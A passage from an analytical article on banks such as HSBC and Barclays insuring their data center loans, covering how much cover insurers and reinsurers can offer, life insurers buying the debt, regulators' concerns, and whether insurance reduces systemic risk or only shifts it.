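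The claim that Barclays wants to lend more is therefore plausible, but the insurance talks alone don't establish it. The case for a contrast with HSBC is even weaker, because HSBC could also be making room under a low internal limit to keep serving data center clients.

The banks' lending after they buy insurance would be better evidence of why they bought it. If Barclays insured half of its $10 billion and its AI loans then grew to $17 billion, it would clearly have used the cover to expand. If its AI loans stayed at $10 billion, cutting risk would look like the main purpose. Applying the same test to HSBC would require its total data center lending before and after any deal. Neither bank appears to publish such a total, so outsiders would have to rely on announcements of new loans, which can overstate how much each bank keeps.

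## How much data center credit risk insurers can take

In May 2026, five months before the HSBC and Barclays talks became public, the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson released a survey of credit risk insurers. The insurers had increased their exposure to data center finance, and several said they were "approaching sector limits or are already full on data center exposure," Claims Journal reported. The warning came from providers of non-trade credit insurance, the kind HSBC was discussing, which covers loans instead of unpaid invoices for goods.

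Claims Journal did not say how many insurers took part in the survey, or how many "several" meant. The survey therefore shows that some insurers were running out of capacity, but not how much the whole market had left.

Willis earns money by arranging policies, so it might stress scarcity to persuade banks that they need expert help or should buy early. But it also wants banks to believe that cover is available, and claiming that insurers are full doesn't help with that. Alex Wolfson of Marsh, a rival broker, told CNBC much the same thing in the spring, so the claim is probably true, though both firms have the same commercial interests.

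### Who sells the cover and how much there is

Banks buy this insurance mainly from specialist teams at general insurers and reinsurers, many of them in London. The industry usually calls it credit and political risk insurance, because the same underwriters often cover losses from events such as a government seizing a project.

The London team of The Hartford, a US insurer, is known to cover non-payment of data center project debt. Ryan Murphy, an underwriter on the team, said in an undated article that it was "more cautious" about data centers that host AI and was still working out how to support such deals. The article cites nothing later than 2023, so the team may have changed its approach since. No public information links The Hartford, or any other named insurer, to the talks with HSBC.

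Firms in IACPM's bank survey had insured $28.2 billion of project finance at the end of 2024, which is still the best guide to the size of the market. That figure measures cover already sold, and insurers' remaining capacity could be much larger or smaller.

Insurers also take on bank loan risk by guaranteeing slices of SRTs. A separate survey by IACPM found that insurers protected about €4.7 billion of these slices in 2025, up from €2.7 billion in 2024. The 2025 protection covered 69 deals, an average of about €68 million each. The total includes many kinds of loans, so it shows a growing appetite for bank credit risk in general, but an insurer with that appetite could easily not want more exposure to data centers.

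Premium forecasts give a rough idea of possible demand. Swiss Re Institute's *Time to build* (2026) estimates that data centers could generate $91 billion in insurance premiums by 2030, including $9 billion for credit and surety. Surety bonds pay out if a builder fails to complete a contract, so only part of the $9 billion is for loan insurance. If half were for loan insurance, spread evenly over five years, and cover cost 1% a year, the premiums would pay for about $90 billion of cover at any one time. That is more than three times all the insured project finance in the IACPM survey.

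The $90 billion figure is an illustration based on a forecast by a company that sells reinsurance. It would be only 6% of the $1.5 trillion in outside capital that Morgan Stanley expects data centers to need through 2028. Even if this insurance market grew very fast, most data center debt would remain uninsured.

No reliable public figure exists for the most cover a bank could buy on one loan. Brokers can add up the maximum that each insurer might offer, but a bank could not count on getting the total. Some insurers would decline because they dislike the borrower, and others because they already have too much exposure to its tenant.

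Some much larger figures in news reports are for insurance on the data center projects themselves, not insurance that pays a bank after a loan default. *Willis urges data centre sector to rethink insurance buying* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026) reported that Willis put the capacity available to data centers at up to $15 billion. Marsh's Nimbus facility offers up to $2.7 billion in cover for data center construction in Britain and the rest of Europe.

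### Why insurers' limits fill quickly

Credit insurers limit their exposure for much the same reasons as banks. A typical insurer might have one limit for each borrower, another for each tenant or guarantor behind the borrowers, and a third for the whole sector.

Suppose an insurer will risk at most $75 million on one borrower, $200 million on one tenant and $500 million on all data centers. It covers $50 million on each of four loans to separate project companies, all of which lease their buildings to the same hyperscaler. Together the loans reach the tenant limit, so the insurer can't cover a loan on a fifth building leased to that hyperscaler, even though each borrower is below its limit and $300 million of the data center limit is unused.

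The same insurer would be willing to cover a loan with a different tenant. Adding up unused sector limits therefore overstates the cover available for any particular loan, most of all for loans that depend on the most common tenants.

Different tenants may also rely on the same customer. OpenAI has promised to spend nearly $590 billion on cloud services from Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, according to 金融界's *险资成 AI 算力新金主* (2026), a Chinese financial news article. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion order backlog. If an insurer has loans on three buildings, one leased to each of these companies, all three loans depend partly on OpenAI, though the insurer may count them as separate risks.

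The dependence is weaker for Microsoft and Amazon, which could pay their rent from other business. Oracle has less other business to draw on, and S&P cut Oracle's credit rating in July to BBB-, one step above junk.

Insurers may not know which large company is behind a loan. The reinsurance broker Willis Re warned that financing through project companies hides who is behind the risk (Recamara, 2026, *Data centres are credit market’s exposure of the decade*). The underwriter of a single loan can usually read the lease to find out, but the problem is greater for an insurer with a share of a large portfolio or a reinsurer that covers many insurers' policies.

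Willis Re pointed out that one data center can also expose an insurer to losses on credit, surety, property and cyber insurance. If a construction company collapses, an insurer might have to pay on a surety bond and later on a bank's credit policy for the same site. A cautious insurer would count both exposures against its limits.

Large, long loans use up an insurer's limits quickly and keep them full. An insurer that covers $50 million of invoices due in 90 days can use that capacity about four times a year. If it covers $50 million of a seven-year construction loan, it may have to wait years for repayments to free much of the limit. A careful insurer sets aside capacity for the full amount from the start, even if the bank hasn't yet paid out the whole loan, because it has promised to cover what the bank lends later too.

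This makes the Barclays and HSBC requests very different in practice. If 40 insurers each had a $500 million sector limit that was already 70% full, they would have $6 billion of room between them. Covering half of Barclays' $10 billion would use $5 billion of it. Covering half of HSBC's $1 billion SRT portfolio would use only $500 million, assuming HSBC wanted to insure that portfolio.

HSBC could still have trouble finding cover if its loans had popular tenants, or if insurers had already promised their remaining capacity to Barclays. The Willis survey also makes it more plausible that HSBC switched from a pure data center portfolio to a broader group of loans because insurers had reached their limits for the sector, though nobody has reported that insurers told HSBC this.

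### Where more capacity could come from

An insurer can sell more cover if it passes part of the risk to a reinsurer, which insures insurance companies. In the simplest arrangement, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of every policy's premiums and losses. An insurer willing to keep $500 million of data center risk could write $1.25 billion of cover if reinsurers took 60%. The bank would still claim the full amount from the insurer, which would collect the reinsurers' share from them.

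Reinsurers have plenty of capital in total, but it has to support every kind of insurance, including cover for hurricanes and earthquakes. Insurance Times cited a Gallagher Re estimate of $660 billion for the first half of 2025. It warned that a large economic downturn could quickly restrict the reinsurance available for trade credit. Reinsurance for loans would probably be restricted too. Banks looking for new cover would suffer most, because reinsurance contracts often continue to cover policies that an insurer has already written.

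Reinsurance also concentrates the risk. If one reinsurer took 60% of the $1.25 billion from each of four insurers, it would have $3 billion at risk in data centers, and it would know less about the loans than the insurers do. Willis Re said in *US surety reinsurers absorb volatility as primaries profit* (Recamara, 2026) that reinsurers cannot always see the hyperscaler behind a data center risk. Large defaults by contractors and projects were already costing reinsurers money in US surety, though the insurers selling the bonds had low losses overall. A reinsurer with that experience might well want a higher price to take on data center loans.

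Higher premiums could persuade insurers to raise their limits, but there is a limit to what banks will pay. In the earlier example, insuring half of a construction loan at a 1% premium raised the bank's return on capital from 13% to about 16%. A 2% premium on the insured $50 million would cost $1 million a year, leaving the bank about $1.3 million after tax on $10.5 million of capital, a return of just under 13%. The bank might still buy the cover to stay within its exposure limits, or because it had a better use for the freed capital, but the insurance would no longer improve the return on the loan itself.

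So far, though, credit insurance prices in general have been falling. Members of the trade body ICISA (2026) reported in the first quarter that prices were softening, even as they worried more about credit deterioration and insolvencies. Global Reinsurance's *Howden Re expects disciplined growth and gradual softening* gave a similar outlook for credit and political risk insurance.

Prices can fall even if insurers are full, as long as they have spare capital but already hold too much of one kind of risk. Such an insurer would compete hard to cover a food company's loan but turn down a loan to another data center. Swiss Re Institute likewise argues that the main constraint on insuring data centers is confidence in measuring and diversifying the risk, not a shortage of capital. Its analysis mostly covers physical damage, but the argument applies at least as well to loan defaults.

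Claims may eventually push prices up. *Global CPRI Claims Review 2025* (Simpson, 2026) reports that Willis's clients and insurers had more new credit and political risk claims in 2025 than Willis expected, and that total claims were the highest in five years. These claims came from the whole market, so they are not evidence that data center loans were failing.

New insurers would add capacity because their limits would be unused. Ten newcomers willing to take $200 million each would add $2 billion, or two-fifths of what Barclays would need to cover half its debt. They would need strong credit ratings for banks to get much capital relief, and underwriters who understand leases, power contracts and chips. Global Reinsurance listed a shortage of talent among the constraints on the market. Newcomers would also reach their limits, as other insurers do, if banks kept bringing them exposure to the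 same tenants.

Insurers could insure more lending within their existing limits by changing what their policies cover. Insurance Business reported in April that Marsh was working on excess-of-loss and portfolio policies for banks and private credit funds. Under an excess-of-loss policy, the insurer pays only for losses above an agreed amount, up to a maximum.

In the invented $1 billion pool of eight loans from the SRT example, investors bear the first $80 million of losses, and an insurer could cover the next $120 million. If five loans defaulted with a 30% loss on each, the losses would total $187.5 million and the bank would pay none of it. The policy would use $120 million of insurer capacity, compared with $500 million for insuring half of every loan.

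The insurer would rarely have to pay if defaults were unrelated, but it probably would in an AI slump, when its other data center policies were also producing claims. An insurer might therefore charge a high price for this layer or refuse to sell much of it. The capital rules also treat this layer differently from a fixed share of a loan, so the bank would have to calculate separately whether it got any useful capital relief.

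The growth of property insurance for data centers gives some reason to hope that credit insurers can take on more risk too. Tom Harper of the broker Gallagher told CNBC that insuring a $20 billion campus on reasonable terms was nearly impossible in 2023, but that by 2026 such requests came up weekly. Insurers have been able to cover these campuses partly by sharing each one among more companies. Credit insurers can share loans too, but a collapse in demand for AI computing could cause many data center loans to default at once, whereas a fire at one data center doesn't make a fire at a distant one more likely.

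### Life insurers as buyers of the debt

Life insurers also take data center credit risk, but by investing their own money. They invest the premiums from annuities and life insurance in bonds and loans until they have to pay the money out.

Suppose a life insurer buys $50 million of a data center's debt at a 6.5% yield, while a credit insurer covers $50 million of a bank's loan to the same project for a premium of 1% a year. The life insurer provides $50 million at the start and earns about $3.3 million a year. The credit insurer provides no money upfront and earns $500,000 a year. If the project defaults and lenders eventually recover 70%, each insurer loses $15 million, before counting what it has earned.

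Life insurers and the asset managers that invest for them can put far more money into this debt than credit insurers can cover. For Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana, for example, a separate company issued $27 billion of debt maturing in 2049, with a yield of 6.58% and an A+ rating from S&P. 金融界 reported that the asset manager Pimco bought about $18 billion and BlackRock more than $3 billion. Both manage money for insurers and other clients, so not all of these purchases can be counted as insurers' holdings.

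Insurers have been shifting into private debt more broadly. Private placements, which borrowers sell directly to a small group of investors, made up 23.4% of US life insurers' bonds in 2025, up from 18.3% in 2021, according to S&P Global (2026). European insurers had 5.8% of their total assets in private credit in the second quarter of 2025, the highest share since 2016. These figures show that insurers are keen on the type of debt that data centers often issue, but they include lending to all kinds of companies, so they don't show how much data center debt insurers own.

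Insurers' exposure to data center credit is likely to grow. In Mercer's survey *2026 Global Insurance Investments*, 40% of insurers were interested in investing in investment-grade direct lending and private placements. In August, the chip company Nvidia signed a preliminary agreement with Apollo, BlackRock, KKR and other investment firms to raise more than $500 billion for computing equipment. Much of that money could come from insurance customers, because Apollo owns the annuity company Athene and KKR controls the life insurer Global Atlantic.

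Life insurers have limits too, although Brannin McBee, a co-founder of the neocloud CoreWeave who wants to borrow from insurers, described the money available from them as unlimited. Life insurers generally want investment-grade ratings, which data center debt often gets from a strong tenant's promise to pay. 金融界 points out that such a promise is convincing from Microsoft or Meta but much less so from an AI developer that is still losing money.

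Life insurers could indirectly free up capacity at credit insurers. Once a data center is open, its owner may sell long-term bonds to life insurers and use the money to repay the construction loan. The bank's credit policy then ends, and the credit insurer can use that part of its limit for another loan. If life insurers stopped buying the bonds, banks would keep their construction loans for longer, and those loans would keep using up credit insurers' limits.

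### What worries supervisors

The Bank of England has been warning about AI debt since at least December 2025, when it said that deeper links between AI companies and credit markets could turn a fall in asset prices into losses on lending, according to Business Recorder's *UK banks can handle financial unrest amid AI fears*. The Bank also said that British banks had passed a stress test and could keep supporting the economy in much worse conditions.

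By July 2026, the Bank of England was also concerned about how companies were borrowing. *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) listed AI companies' increasingly complex and opaque debt among the threats. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026) reported that weaknesses in credit markets had persisted and in some cases grown since December, though the British financial system remained resilient. The Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) used data only up to June 25, so it does not cover the strain in debt markets that autumn.

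The November report came after it. Reuters (2026), in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, reported that the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this made stress more likely to spread. The biggest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The warning was about AI borrowing as a whole and doesn't show that the Bank objected to credit insurance or to HSBC's plan. But a policy that moves losses from a bank to an insurer adds another financial connection for supervisors to track.

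A group that helps set standards for US insurance regulators, presumably the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, is examining whether data center debt creates credit risks for insurers and the wider financial system, according to AI Directory's summary of Financial Times reporting. Because the summary focuses on the bonds and loans that insurers own, the inquiry seems to be mainly about life insurers and other investors, and less about companies that sell credit insurance to banks.

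The US Treasury planned its own meetings with insurance regulators about private credit in general. Lion Specialty's *What 534 Insurance C-Suite Leaders Are Actually Worried About*, an industry newsletter, listed the consistency of private credit ratings and the use of offshore reinsurance among the topics. Both could matter for data centers, because a generous rating can make a risky loan look suitable for a life insurer, and offshore reinsurance can make it harder to see who would bear any losses.

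### Whether insurance reduces the risk or only moves it

Credit insurance doesn't make a data center's tenant more likely to pay its rent. If a data center fails and its lenders lose $300 million, insurance changes who loses the money but not the total. Insurance could also increase the risk, because banks can use it to lend more.

In the earlier example, a bank with $10 billion of AI loans insured half of them and used all the freed capital to make more half-insured loans, bringing its total to $17.3 billion. If every loan then lost 30%, the bank and its insurers would together lose about $5.2 billion, compared with $3 billion on the original uninsured loans. The bank would be a little safer because its own share would fall from $3 billion to $2.6 billion, but total losses across the financial system would be 73% higher.

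That comparison exaggerates the effect if private credit funds and bond investors, who also want to lend to data centers, would have made the extra loans anyway. Total lending would then be about the same with or without insurance, and the main difference would be who held the loans.

There is a good case for spreading the losses. A $3 billion loss could badly damage a bank with $10 billion of capital. If 20 insurers shared half of it equally, the bank would lose $1.5 billion and each insurer $75 million. The bank and the insurers might all survive a loss that would have left an uninsured bank unable to lend. Bank failures are unusually harmful because depositors can withdraw money quickly and businesses depend on banks for payments and credit.

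Insurers usually have more time to pay, because a credit policy has a waiting period and may let the insurer pay in installments over several years. AIG, the insurance group that the US government rescued in 2008, had sold credit default swaps that required it to hand over cash as prices fell, before most of the underlying debt had defaulted. An ordinary credit insurance policy has no such requirement. A panic about AI could cut the market value of a data center loan by a third without leading to a claim, as long as the borrower kept paying.

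But spreading losses among insurers helps less if those insurers are also exposed to data centers in other ways. If the same 20 insurers covered ten banks with similar loans, a slump could cost each insurer $750 million instead of $75 million. Some might also own data center debt through a life insurance business and hold shares in the hyperscalers. 金融界 describes how losses could pass from AI projects through private credit funds to life insurers, then to annuity holders and the state funds that protect them. Banks could be hit again if those insurers sold assets or stopped selling new credit cover.

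Credit insurance probably makes a bank failure less likely when the amounts are modest and many strong insurers share them. HSBC's plan could well meet those conditions, since even half of a $1 billion portfolio would be small for the companies involved. The argument is weaker for the banking industry as a whole, because many banks would rely on the same insurers to cover the same tenants.

Insurers' limits frustrate banks, but they also contain risk. An insurer that refuses to cover a fifth loan dependent on the same hyperscaler keeps its own exposure to that company from growing. It can do this only if it knows who the tenant is, and no single insurer can see what the others have covered. In Britain, the PRA supervises both banks and insurers, so it could in principle ask each for its exposure to a particular tenant and add up the figures. This would be harder in the US, where states supervise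 insurers and federal agencies oversee the largest banks.
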